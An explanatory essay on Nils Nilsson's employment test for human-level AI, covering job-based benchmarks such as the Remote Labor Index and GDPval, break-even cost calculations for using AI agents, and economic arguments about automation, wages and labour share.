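# Automating human work, and using job tests to measure progress toward human-level AI

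## Human-level AI defined by the jobs it could do

The employment test measures progress toward human-level artificial intelligence (AI) by the fraction of paid human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and an early leader of AI research, proposed it in a 2005 magazine article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* Human-level AI means AI that can do the range of things people can do. Many researchers now call it artificial general intelligence (AGI).

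In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984), Nilsson had already asked whether machines that can reason, judge and perceive would reduce the need for human work and so cause unemployment, and he set out two opposing views. That question is easily confused with the later employment test, which concerns only whether a machine is able to do a job. A machine may be able to do a job without being cheaper than a person, and even if it is cheaper, employers may not have automated the work.

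### The test Nilsson wanted to replace

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to decide whether a machine is intelligent. A human interrogator exchanges text messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. If interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person, the machine passes. Turing meant the game to be very general, since the conversation can cover almost any subject.

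By 2005 researchers had been complaining about the Turing test for decades. Some thought it too easy because human judges are fallible, while others thought it too hard because the machine has to deceive and the person need only be honest. In *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, published in the same issue of *AI Magazine* as Nilsson's article, Cohen (2005) mentioned further criticisms that the test is too behavioural, too dependent on language and cut off from the physical world.

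Machines can now pass the Turing test, at least in a short version. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes each. OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5, instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang, convinced interrogators that it was the human 73 percent of the time. Without those instructions, the figure was 36 percent. For ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, it was 23 percent. Interrogators made small talk in most games, and their stated reasons for their verdicts concerned writing style more than knowledge or reasoning. The result is therefore good evidence that GPT-4.5 can imitate a stranger in a text chat, but weak evidence that it could do a paralegal's job. Researchers still use the test, and *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) used GPT-4 and GPT-5 as interrogators alongside 3,824 people.

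Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a machine can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. Nilsson was also interested in substitution, but according to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), he cared only whether a system could do the useful things that people do, not whether it could fool people into thinking it was human.

### The claim, the test and the list

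Nilsson began his 2005 article by arguing that achieving human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) made this the practical goal of its research roadmap, arguing that human intelligence is too varied to measure completely and in fine detail.

To pass the test, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform. Progress is measured as "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines". Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the test is far too difficult and that nobody will ever automate all those jobs. His answer, in a passage reprinted by the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", since people do all of those jobs.

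Nilsson had a wide range of work in mind. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, a lecture to Stanford students, Nilsson (2008) showed a slide listing 22 of the more than 1,500 occupations in America's Job Bank under the question "Can they be automated?" The 22 included dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, paralegal, financial examiner, geographer, and marriage and family counselor. In *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson (2010) confirmed that the test covers paid work of every kind, from unskilled labour to management.

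Each of the 22 occupations on this list is worth about 4.5 percentage points, so a machine that could do only the work of a proofreader and a paralegal would score 9 percent. At least eight of the occupations are mainly physical work, so a system confined to a computer could score at most about 64 percent, however well it wrote and reasoned. Nilsson's formulation contains no weights, and counting every occupation equally gives a geographer the same weight as a retail salesperson, although there are far more salespeople.

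It also leaves "acceptably" undefined. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) offers a usable modern definition, under which work is acceptable if a supervisor, client or regulator would find it satisfactory, though not necessarily perfect. A person may briefly check the output, but if they have to revise it substantially, the machine has not done the work. The paper's instructions also treat any work that needs bodily presence or manual dexterity as beyond AI at every current stage, which would exclude much of Nilsson's list from the outset.

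"Job" is also a loose word, and most later research replaces it with two narrower ones. An occupation is a kind of job, such as paralegal. A task is one unit of work within an occupation, such as drafting a contract summary. The standard American source for both is O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the tasks and abilities each requires. The version used in one well-known study lists 923 occupations and 18,939 tasks, or roughly twenty tasks per occupation, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026).

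The dishwasher on Nilsson's list shows why the distinction between automating a task and automating a job matters. Machines have washed dishes for generations, but restaurants still employ people as dishwashers to scrape, load, unload and stack dishes, and to scrub the pans that do not fit in the machine. Bessen (2020) finds that a given technology tends to automate a particular task, and that automation rarely eliminates a whole job.

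A list of occupations can also miss work. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) criticizes Nilsson's test for counting conspicuous, paid jobs while ignoring unpaid and unnoticed labour. The list includes home health aides, for example, but not people who care for a parent at home without pay. Every job also has parts that nobody writes down, so a machine might do everything in an occupation's description and still do less than the person who held the job.

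### Able to automate, or already automated

Later in the 2005 article, Nilsson amended the test so that it depends on "whether or not we have the capability to automate" jobs, even if no one has actually automated them. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, quotes the amendment in MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013).

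Part of Nilsson's reason was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as buggy-whip making did. That trade shrank because cars replaced horse-drawn buggies, without any machine having to master whip-making. Measuring AI by the number of vanished occupations would wrongly credit AI with the loss of those jobs.

People may go on doing a job for years after a machine becomes able to do it. As Bessen points out, firms can turn down a new technology if it costs more than the extra profit it brings. Early versions also often perform poorly. In *Testing The Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) measured actual automation directly, using 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019. Figures like these record what employers have done under the prices and habits of the time. They are not scores on the employment test, and a high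 score on the test would not by itself change them.

The amendment seems right, since Nilsson's claim was about what machines could do, but it makes the test harder to run. An inspector can see whether machines do the packing in a factory, but finding out whether they *could* do it takes a trial or an expert's guess. Muehlhauser suggested a vocational exam for each job. Today the usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of items with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems.

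The computer scientist Ernest Davis observes that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. A machine could then fail every test of a job as people now do it and still make the job unnecessary. Nilsson's test would miss this, which is reasonable for a test meant to track human-level ability but makes it a poor way to forecast employment.

### What a high score would prove

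Nilsson claims that if human-level AI exists, machines can do most paid jobs. A low score on the job tests therefore shows that human-level AI does not exist yet. A high score does not show that it exists, because thousands of special-purpose programs, such as one for proofreading, one for packing boxes and one for booking conventions, could together pass many tests without any of them being able to learn a similar job.

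Adams and colleagues give two examples of such narrow systems. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else without substantial reprogramming. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but moving it to insurance or call-centre work would have required new programming as well as new data. They compare this to operating on a person's brain before each new kind of task. Muehlhauser imagines a "Kludge AI" that combines many of the best narrow programs. It would be superhuman at a few things and terrible at most, and it might not be able to apply what it had learned in one field to another.

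Earlier thresholds have failed in this way. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues, among the founders of AI, wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Successful chess machines were later built, but they lacked the rest of human intellect. Muehlhauser makes a similar point about driverless cars. A researcher in the 1960s might have seen one as proof of general intelligence, but Google got its car onto the road partly by mapping almost every street in advance.

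Nilsson knew about the gap, and argued for building general-purpose systems that can learn a job rather than a separate program for each. But the fraction doesn't capture the difference, because its wording refers to "programs" and "machines" in the plural. The obvious fix is to count only the jobs that a single system can do or learn to do. This also fits the point about buggy whips, because a system that can learn will keep its score as old jobs disappear and new ones come in, while a collection of fixed programs will lose it.

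Some critics think that repair does not go far enough. The AI researcher François Chollet, whose view appears in the compilation *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, considers automating most valuable work a useful goal but the wrong measure of intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so he considers skill at any given set of tasks a poor proxy for it. Nilsson could accept much of this. In his 2010 book, he wrote that human-level AI implies "(at least)" the ability to build machines that do what we now pay people to do. Passing the test is therefore a minimum requirement, and there could be others.

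Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, two AI researchers who also argued against the Turing test, rejected the goal of human-level AI. They said that aeroplanes fly without imitating birds, that programs already beat people at many things, and that there is no shortage of humans. Nilsson replied that people would pursue the goal anyway, partly to understand the brain and partly because employers would want something less expensive than a human.

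Another objection is that the test is unfair. Muehlhauser preferred it to the other definitions of AGI available at the time, but doubted that any single human could pass vocational exams for a long list of jobs. The answer in the post is that an unusually able person might pass nearly all of them given a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could train much faster. That is a fair answer, but it changes what "human-level" means, because a full score matches a whole workforce. One ordinary person would score a few percent at best, and Nilsson's remark that humans do all of those jobs is true only of humans taken together.

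### Other thresholds

Muehlhauser ranked Nilsson's employment test as the most demanding of four tests. The least demanding was a version of the Turing test with a 30-minute conversation that includes sound and pictures. Next was the coffee test, in which a robot enters an average American house and works out how to make coffee, including finding the machine, the buttons and the coffee. The idea goes back to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who predicted in 2007 that nobody would ever build such a robot. The Foresight Institute treats the coffee test as a special case of Nilsson's test, because housekeeper is on Nilsson's list of jobs and the work includes making coffee in unfamiliar kitchens, among many other tasks.

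The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed the robot college student test, in which a robot must enrol at a university, take classes as people do, and earn a degree. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* notes that language models can now pass degree-level exams without attending the classes. This undercuts part of the test, because much of its purpose was to see whether a machine could learn as a student does.

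More recent proposals tie the test more closely to the economy. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) proposes giving an AI $100,000 and a few months to make $1 million on a retail website. A person would only approve certain steps and open the bank account. This test measures the result, whatever mix of jobs the AI does to achieve it. MIT professor David Mindell instead chose a single occupation from Nilsson's list. According to MIT News, he proposed the duties of a home health aide as a Turing test for AI.

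Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has described an "economic Turing test" for agents, which are AI models that take many steps by themselves, using tools such as files, browsers and programs. An agent passes the test for a job if an employer would hire it after a trial period without knowing that it is an agent. Mann's threshold is half of all jobs, weighted by money. Under this weighting, a system could pass in most occupations and still fall short because it failed in the ones that account for most of the pay.

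Some definitions require more than acceptable work. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey answered by 352 AI researchers, asked in one version of its question when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Like Nilsson's amendment, this wording does not require anyone to have adopted the machines. The employment test has no condition about cost, so a machine might do every job on Nilsson's list acceptably and still not meet the survey's "more cheaply" condition.

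## When a machine costs less than a worker

In his 1984 article, Nilsson concluded that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil. The argument is about cost, and it has three premises:

1. AI will be able to do anything people can do, including any new jobs that AI creates.
2. Whether producers automate a task depends mainly on what a machine costs compared with a person, for work of a given speed and quality.
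3. AI is cheap and getting cheaper.

The first premise is the claim behind the employment test, extended to jobs that do not exist yet. Nilsson needed the extension because a common reply to fears of automation is that new technology creates new work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) defends a similar view with the example of the electronic calculator. The calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, but they could retrain for work that no calculator could do. An AI with the general skills of a person could do the new jobs too. Current systems are not yet that capable. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

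The second premise compares the cost of a machine and a worker when both produce work of the same quality, so a chatbot that costs a tenth of a clerk's wage but gets half its answers wrong is not a counterexample. This condition makes the premise plausible but hard to apply to AI, because a producer who gives a job to an AI model does not know how good the result is until someone has checked it.

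The third premise is too weak to support the argument. A machine can be cheap and still cost more than a person, particularly on a long project where an agent runs for hours and usually fails. For the argument to hold, AI must become cheaper than people at the same quality, in one kind of work after another.

According to Nilsson's "law of reduction", producers go on replacing labour for as long as it remains a significant part of their costs. Suppose a firm spends $100 on each unit of its product, $60 of it on wages, and finds a machine that does $40 worth of that labour for $5. The unit now costs $65, and wages are still $20 of that, or 31 percent, so the firm has a reason to look for another machine. But a cheaper method may not exist, so "law" is a strong word for this.

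Nilsson made an exception for societies that choose to keep people employed even where machines would cost less, for example by requiring a human pharmacist behind every counter. But he did not think people should want to keep their work for its own sake. He wrote that most would probably rather do something other than their present jobs.

### The break-even point

Suppose a client can pay a person to do a project for a price H, or can try an AI agent first. The attempt costs A, and having a person review the result costs R. With probability p the work is acceptable and the client is finished. Otherwise the client throws it away and pays the person after all. The expected cost of trying the AI first is

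A + R + (1 − p) × H

and this is less than H whenever

A + R < p × H.

Trying the AI first saves money on average if the attempt and the review together cost less than the human price multiplied by the AI's chance of success. This can be true even when the chance is low. On a $1,000 job with a 10 percent chance of success, the attempt and review must cost less than $100.

The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of 240 freelance projects run by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, provides real figures for this calculation. The freelancers' prices average $632.60. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, gives automation rates for Anthropic's models of 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Multiplying these rates by the average price gives break-even amounts of about $100 and $53. An issue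 of the center's newsletter, *AISN #76*, had put Fable 5 at 16.1 percent, which would make the first amount $102.

The July post also gives the cap on each agent's spending per project, which was $50 by default and $150 for Fable 5. Fable 5's cap was higher because Anthropic charges more for it per token, the small unit of text used for billing, and the Center for AI Safety wanted most projects to finish within the cap. Before paying for any review, a client who tried Fable 5 on every project would have lost about $50 per project if it had spent the full $150 each time. With Opus 4.8 spending its full $50, the client would have gained less than $3 per project.

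The cost of reviewing the work would cancel even that small gain. The benchmark's graders took 11.4 minutes on average to decide whether a piece of work was acceptable. The freelancers' average price and average working time imply a rate of about $22 an hour, so a review of that length would cost around $4. A real client might need longer, since the graders had a professional's finished version to compare with.

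However, the agents spent less than the caps on many projects. With a $4 review, trying Fable 5 first would save money if its average spending was below about $96. The prices also aren't adjusted for inflation. Mazeika and colleagues note that most of the projects with known dates were completed in the previous five years, so both the cost of the same work and the break-even sums would be somewhat higher now.

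A larger uncertainty is whether success depends on price. In the benchmark's first results, all six agents succeeded mostly on cheaper projects, so multiplying the success rate by the average price overstates their break-even sums. Manus, the best of them, completed 2.5 percent of the projects but earned only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 percent of the value. Using the share of value instead of the success rate cuts Manus's break-even sum from about $16 to less than $8. If the projects Fable 5 completed were also worth about half the average, its break-even sum would be near $48.

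The early pattern is based on a handful of successes and may not hold for newer models. The Center for AI Safety found that newer models' success rates did not fall on projects that took humans longer, and if anything rose slightly. Longer projects presumably tend to cost more, so this is some evidence against applying the old discount to Fable 5.

Most of the projects also cost less than the average, and half cost $200 or less. The break-even sum for Fable 5 is about $32 on a $200 project and $790 on a $5,000 project. The same agent may therefore save money for a client with a few expensive projects and lose money for one with many small ones.

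### Knowing which jobs to hand over

Mazeika and colleagues measure savings differently, with a metric they call autoflation. For each project, they take the human price or the cost of the cheapest successful AI attempt, whichever is lower. Autoflation is the percentage by which this reduces the cost of the whole set of projects. A failed attempt counts as infinitely expensive, so a project with no successful attempt is counted at the human price. The calculation leaves out the money spent on failed attempts and the cost of review.

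Autoflation thus measures what a client could save by knowing in advance which projects the AI can do. Suppose again that every project costs $632.60 and every Fable 5 attempt costs $150. A client who knows this in advance saves an average of about $76 per project. A client who has to try the AI on every project loses an average of $50 per project, because they also spend an average of $126 per project on failed attempts.

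Real clients are somewhere in between, because some kinds of work are predictably easier for AI. In the first round of the benchmark, agents did best at audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts. If an agent succeeded half the time at one of these, the break-even sum at the average price would be $316. This is a reason to expect firms to automate some kinds of task early, even if AI does not pay on average across all tasks.

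### What "100 times cheaper" leaves out

When it launched GDPval, its benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, OpenAI published a much more favourable comparison. *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reported that leading models were roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than industry experts. OpenAI added that these figures cover only the model's running time and the price of using it. They leave out the time people spend checking the work, asking for changes and fitting the result into the rest of the job.

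In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of the saving remains after review and rework, using the same kind of calculation as above. Across 220 tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at median wages for the occupation. Reviewing a model's work took an expert 109 minutes, worth $86. The table shows how many times cheaper each OpenAI model was than an expert working alone, so a figure below 1 means using the model cost more.

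| Model | Chance of beating the expert's work | Price of the model alone | One try, then an expert redoes failures | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-5 itself costs about 76 cents a task. Reviewing its output adds $86, and the 61 percent chance that an expert has to redo the work adds another $220. The total is $307, a saving of $54, or 15 percent. Review and rework also reduce the speedup from 90 times to 1.12 times.

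At these prices the cost of the model hardly matters, since making GPT-5 free would save only another 76 cents. The model has to succeed often enough to pay for the review. With a review cost of $86 and a human cost of $361, that means succeeding at least about 24 percent of the time. GPT-4o was the cheapest of the four models to run relative to an expert, but its success rate was below that minimum and it lost money. Even a model that always succeeded would still cost about a quarter as much as the expert if an expert spent 109 minutes checking each result.

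In the last column, the expert keeps asking the model to try again until the work is good enough. Each further attempt is worthwhile under the same condition as the first, so repetition helps GPT-5 and makes GPT-4o worse. The calculation assumes the model has the same average chance of success on every attempt. In practice, a model will never get some tasks right, and an expert who kept trying on those would keep reviewing failed work. Patwardhan and colleagues point to an error in the other direction: an expert can improve the instructions after each failure and will get faster at reviewing with practice.

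The calculation also leaves out several costs of human work, and including them would make AI look better. Someone usually reviews a professional's work too, and some of that work is unacceptable. The experts were also more experienced than the median worker whose wage the calculation uses.

The comparison also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes, which would reduce the saving. Other experts examined a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost and rated about 3 percent of its results as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. That is a little under 2 percent of all its work. If reviewers missed all of these, an average loss of about $3,000 each would cancel the whole saving. Reviewers would presumably catch most of them, but skipping the review to save $86 looks much less attractive in medicine or law than in work where mistakes do little harm.

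The result depends even more on the definition of acceptable work. The table counts only work that graders preferred to the expert's. Graders most often rated GPT-5's losing results "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29 percent of those ratings were bad or catastrophic. If a client accepted everything else, GPT-5's success rate would be roughly 82 percent, and using it would be about 2.4 times cheaper than using an expert. Nilsson left "acceptably" undefined in his 2005 test, and here its definition affects the saving far more than the model's price does.

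The law of reduction would predict that producers automate the review next, because human labour still makes up more than 99 percent of the cost after GPT-5 has done its part. The Center for AI Safety tried this with an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index. Human graders accepted 6.25 percent of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the judge accepted 17.9 percent. The human graders had therefore rejected at least 65 percent of the projects that the judge accepted, so a client relying on the judge would save on reviewers but pay for a lot of bad work.

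### The cost of setting up a system

The calculations so far assume that a client buys AI by the job. But a firm may also have to build a system, adapt it to its own work and maintain it. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to estimate how often automation saves money once these costs are included. It covered computer vision, or AI that interprets images, because researchers understood its costs better than those of language models.

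Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking whether ingredients have spoiled takes about 6 percent of a baker's time, and a camera with a trained vision system could do it. The system would save the bakery at most about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to develop and run. A company with 1,000 bakers could save up to $2.9 million a year, and most of the development cost would be no higher. Svanberg and colleagues use the term "minimum viable scale" for the size at which the machine's average cost falls to the human cost.

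They identified 420 vision tasks in O\*NET and surveyed people who knew the jobs about how accurate a worker has to be. They then estimated the cost of an equally accurate system over a five-year life, including engineering, data, training, computing and regular retraining. The estimate assumes that computing gets 22 percent cheaper each year. They compared these costs with wages and found that automation would save U.S. businesses money on only 23 percent of vision work, measured by pay. According to Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, 80 percent of the vision tasks were technically feasible to automate, and much of the difference came from the cost of customising a system for each business.

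This is good evidence for Nilsson's second premise, because what gets automated here depends more on cost than on ability. But the estimate describes systems that firms train for one narrow task. A baker can now show a photograph to a general-purpose model without collecting training data, which removes part of the cost that made the bakery's project uneconomic. The bakery would still have to pay to install the camera and fit the checks into the working day.

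The 2024 calculation covered only cases where a machine fully replaces the worker on a task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, models firms that can choose how accurate a system to build and leave the rest of the task to people. Good accuracy is fairly cheap, but the last improvements towards perfection cost disproportionately more. A firm minimising total cost therefore stops improving the system when the next gain in accuracy would cost more than the labour it saves.

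In this model, individual firms would find it worthwhile to automate about 11 percent of the labour in vision tasks, again measured by pay, and most of that saving comes from partial automation. The earlier estimate was 23 percent, but the methods differ too much for the drop to show that vision systems have become a worse investment. When all firms doing the same task share one system, they split the development cost, and the share of labour worth automating rises sharply. Firms that adopt the shared system typically leave only a small part of the task to people.

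Li and colleagues argue that partial automation will often be the cheapest arrangement in the long run, which conflicts with the law of reduction. They say labour can remain a significant part of the cost because removing the last of it costs more than keeping it. Nilsson's third premise offers a reply, because the point at which automation stops moves as the price of accuracy falls. Li and colleagues agree that it moves, but expect the high cost of near-perfect work to keep people involved in many tasks. However, their result for shared systems favours Nilsson, and a language model that one company sells to everybody is much more like a shared system than like a bakery's own camera.

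### What the same performance costs over time

Testing the third premise means holding performance constant and watching the price. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) provide a small example from programming. They gave AI models 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, for a total of 63 runs per model. Three of Anthropic's models did almost equally well at very different prices:

| Model | Runs solved | Cost of all 63 runs | Cost per solved run |
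|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 | $146 | $2.56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 | $120 | $2.07 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58 | $75 | $1.29 |

The cost per solved run fell by half from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released at the start of September 2026, and the typical run also got faster. These results cover only one kind of work and one company's models, but the third premise predicts this kind of fall.

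On harder work, buyers may use better models to attempt more instead of paying less for the same result. On the Remote Labor Index, spending caps rose along with scores. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives an original cap of $30 a project, when the best agent succeeded 2.5 percent of the time. If that agent had always spent its full budget, it would have cost $1,200 per accepted project. The same calculation gives $600 for Opus 4.8 and about $950 for Fable 5. Assuming agents spend their full caps, the best agent's cost per success therefore fell and then rose again, while the success rate kept rising.

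Agents with similar scores can also differ greatly in how much computing they use. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* is a benchmark of 122 long professional tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 3.1 Pro both passed 43.4 percent of them, but Opus 5.5 produced 21.5 million tokens and Kimi 8.5 million. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6 percent with only 5.1 million. The cost of a finished job depends on both the number of tokens and the price per token, which varies by company, so a price list alone is a poor guide to it. Running time did not simply follow token use. GPT-6 Astra produced fewer tokens than Kimi but ran for 80 hours, compared with 61 for Kimi and 177 for Opus 5.5.

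*GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the newsletter Latent.Space, described the model of that name in its headline as an AI engineer one can hire for less than $6 an hour. Its writers had used more than 20 billion tokens on practical tasks. The experts in GDPval cost about $54 an hour at median wages. The agent's hourly price doesn't account for how much acceptable work it finishes in an hour, or how long someone needs to check it. An hour of expert review in GDPval cost about $47, nearly eight times the agent's advertised price, so for work that needs close checking, most of the bill would still be for the reviewer.

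## Whether cheap machine labour leaves paid work for people

Nilsson concludes that if machines make labour a trivial part of the cost of production, wages will also be a trivial part of income. Every wage is both a cost to the employer and income to the worker, so a country's total income from work equals its total labour cost.

This is correct, but it concerns the proportion of income that goes to workers, which economists call the labour share, and not the amount they earn. Suppose an economy produces goods worth $100 and pays its workers $60. If machines raise output to $10,000 while the labour share falls from 60 percent to 3 percent, the same workers earn $300, which is trivial only in comparison with what the owners of the machines receive.

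Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, describe conditions under which labour's share of income approaches zero while wages grow without limit. In their model, owners can keep adding machines, but each worker has only one body, so capital accumulates faster than human skill and becomes cheap compared with wages. Firms then automate one sector after another. The labour share may stay above zero if robots cannot take over making robots, if firms cannot fully automate some sectors, or if richer people spend more of their income on things humans make. Wage growth also requires essential occupations in which people remain productive enough compared with robots.

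The limited automation so far may already have raised wages while reducing labour's share of income. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, start from the fact that the average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour. Automation lowers the share and raises output per hour, so wages can rise or fall. They estimate that a 1 percent fall in the US labour share raises wages by about 2.4 percent, and that the falling share produced about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They also estimate that a lower share would raise wages in eleven other industrialised countries.

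Their estimate applies to small changes from present conditions. For any fixed amount of capital, a labour share of zero means a wage of zero, so past some point further automation must reduce wages. They also assume competition, and they expect wages to fall if labour's share is shrinking because firms have gained market power. Another weakness is that their formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, and the sign of that logarithm depends on the unit. The logarithm of 250 dollars is positive, but that of 0.25 thousand dollars, the same amount, is negative. The result therefore depends on a convention about how much work a dollar of capital does, and another convention might reverse it.

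*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) links wages and labour's share of income to how easily AI can replace labour. The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, which is high if firms readily switch between inputs when prices change. Labour's share falls whenever this elasticity is above 1, but wages fall only above a second, higher threshold. The paper's estimate lies between the two thresholds, where wages rise and labour's share falls.

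### What comparative advantage guarantees

Nilsson quotes several people on the other side, including Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI. Simon replied by citing comparative advantage, the principle that each producer gains by doing what it is relatively best at, even if another is better at everything.

There is useful work for a person however good a machine is, because the person's work frees the machine for other tasks. Suppose that in an hour a machine can check 100 invoices or write 10 letters, while a person can check 10 invoices or write 5 letters. The machine is faster at both, but writing a letter takes it as long as checking 10 invoices, while it takes the person only as long as checking 2. If the person spends an hour writing 5 letters, the machine has half an hour free to check 50 more invoices.

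Simon conceded that comparative advantage guarantees employment at some wage, but not at a wage above subsistence. In the example, an hour of the person's work saves half an hour of the machine's. If a machine costs $40 an hour, an employer gains by hiring the person at any wage below $20. If the machine's price falls to $2 an hour, nobody will pay the person more than $1, even though the person's comparative advantage in letters hasn't changed.

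In general, a worker's wage cannot be higher than the cost of the machine time needed to do the same work equally well, so wages depend on the price of machine time. If manufacturers can make as many machines as anyone wants, competition pushes that price down towards the cost of building and running them. If chips or electricity are scarce, users bid against each other and the price stays up. For example, if checking an invoice is worth 40 cents and there are too few machines to check them all, an hour of machine time is worth $40 even if running the machine costs pennies, and the letter writer can still earn up to $20.

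*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) puts the same idea into a production function, a formula for how much an economy produces from given inputs:

Y = A × F(K, L + M)

Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is ordinary capital, L is human labour and M is machine labour. Because the formula adds M to L, another machine has the same effect on wages as another worker. The paper concludes that wages fall as machines accumulate. With constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output, wages fall only if machines accumulate faster than ordinary capital such as buildings and vehicles. If both grow at the same rate, each worker has as much equipment as before and wages do not fall.

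### Simon's equation

Simon also had a more optimistic argument, in a 1965 book called *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) works through it. The economy makes a single good, which people can eat or use as capital, and competition keeps its price equal to its cost. If the price is 1, then

wage × labour per unit + (1 + interest rate) × capital per unit = 1.

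The table gives the wage for several combinations of the other three numbers.

| Change | Labour per unit | Capital per unit | Interest rate | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.45 | 0.5 | 10% | 1.00 |
| Less capital needed | 0.45 | 0.4 | 10% | 1.24 |
| Half the labour needed | 0.225 | 0.5 | 10% | 2.00 |
| Half the labour, higher interest | 0.225 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.89 |

Halving the labour needed doubles the wage, because capital still receives 0.55 per unit and the remaining 0.45 goes to half as much labour. Even using less capital benefits workers. But these gains depend on the interest rate staying the same. In the last row, capital receives 0.80 of each unit, and workers are worse off than at the start, although production is more efficient.

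Simon expected interest to stay roughly constant because a higher return would lead people to save more, and the extra capital would bring the return back down. In the example, the wage falls below 1 only if interest rises above 55 percent. Simon thought better technology could lower wages only if new methods needed so much more capital that capital became scarce. The economists Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning later found a more general result: average wages rise if investment goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods. But in a comment on the Digitopoly post, the economist Ben Moll reports that the result does not hold if the supply of capital responds less than perfectly to its price.

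Full automation creates a different problem, because Simon's methods all use some labour. Suppose someone invents a method that needs 0.8 of capital and no labour. At 10 percent interest, a unit costs 0.88 to make and sells for 1, so producers keep expanding. Expansion would normally make workers scarce and lower the return on capital, but this method needs no workers, so producers bid for capital until interest reaches 25 percent. People still using the original method then earn 0.83 instead of 1. If the automatic method needed only 0.5 of capital, interest would rise to 100 percent and those people would earn nothing, because employing them would save no capital. Simon's optimism therefore does not extend to full automation, the case that worried Nilsson.

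More capital can also hurt workers when some labour is still necessary. In a working paper, Acemoglu gives examples in which a larger capital stock lowers wages because it leads firms to automate more. In these examples, saving more reduces wages at first and slows their growth later, whereas in Simon's account it keeps wages high.

### Horses and people

The Nobel Prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief expected human labour to lose its importance as horses had. The United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900, six times as many as in 1840, but three million by 1960, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*

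Earlier machines had not put horses out of work. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that after a railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 to one in about three years. But people and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The railway had taken over one of their tasks and increased demand for the others. The internal combustion engine was different because it eventually took over nearly all their tasks.

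Comparative advantage did not keep horses in work either. The same essay imagines a horse that can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of goods, and a tractor that can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs an acre, the tractor is free to haul another 10 ton-miles. A farmer who earns less from that hauling than it costs to keep the horse will get rid of the horse. Tractors made horses cheaper to feed, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but horses also needed shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time. Cheap machine-made goods would help badly paid people in the same limited way, since they would not make land any cheaper.

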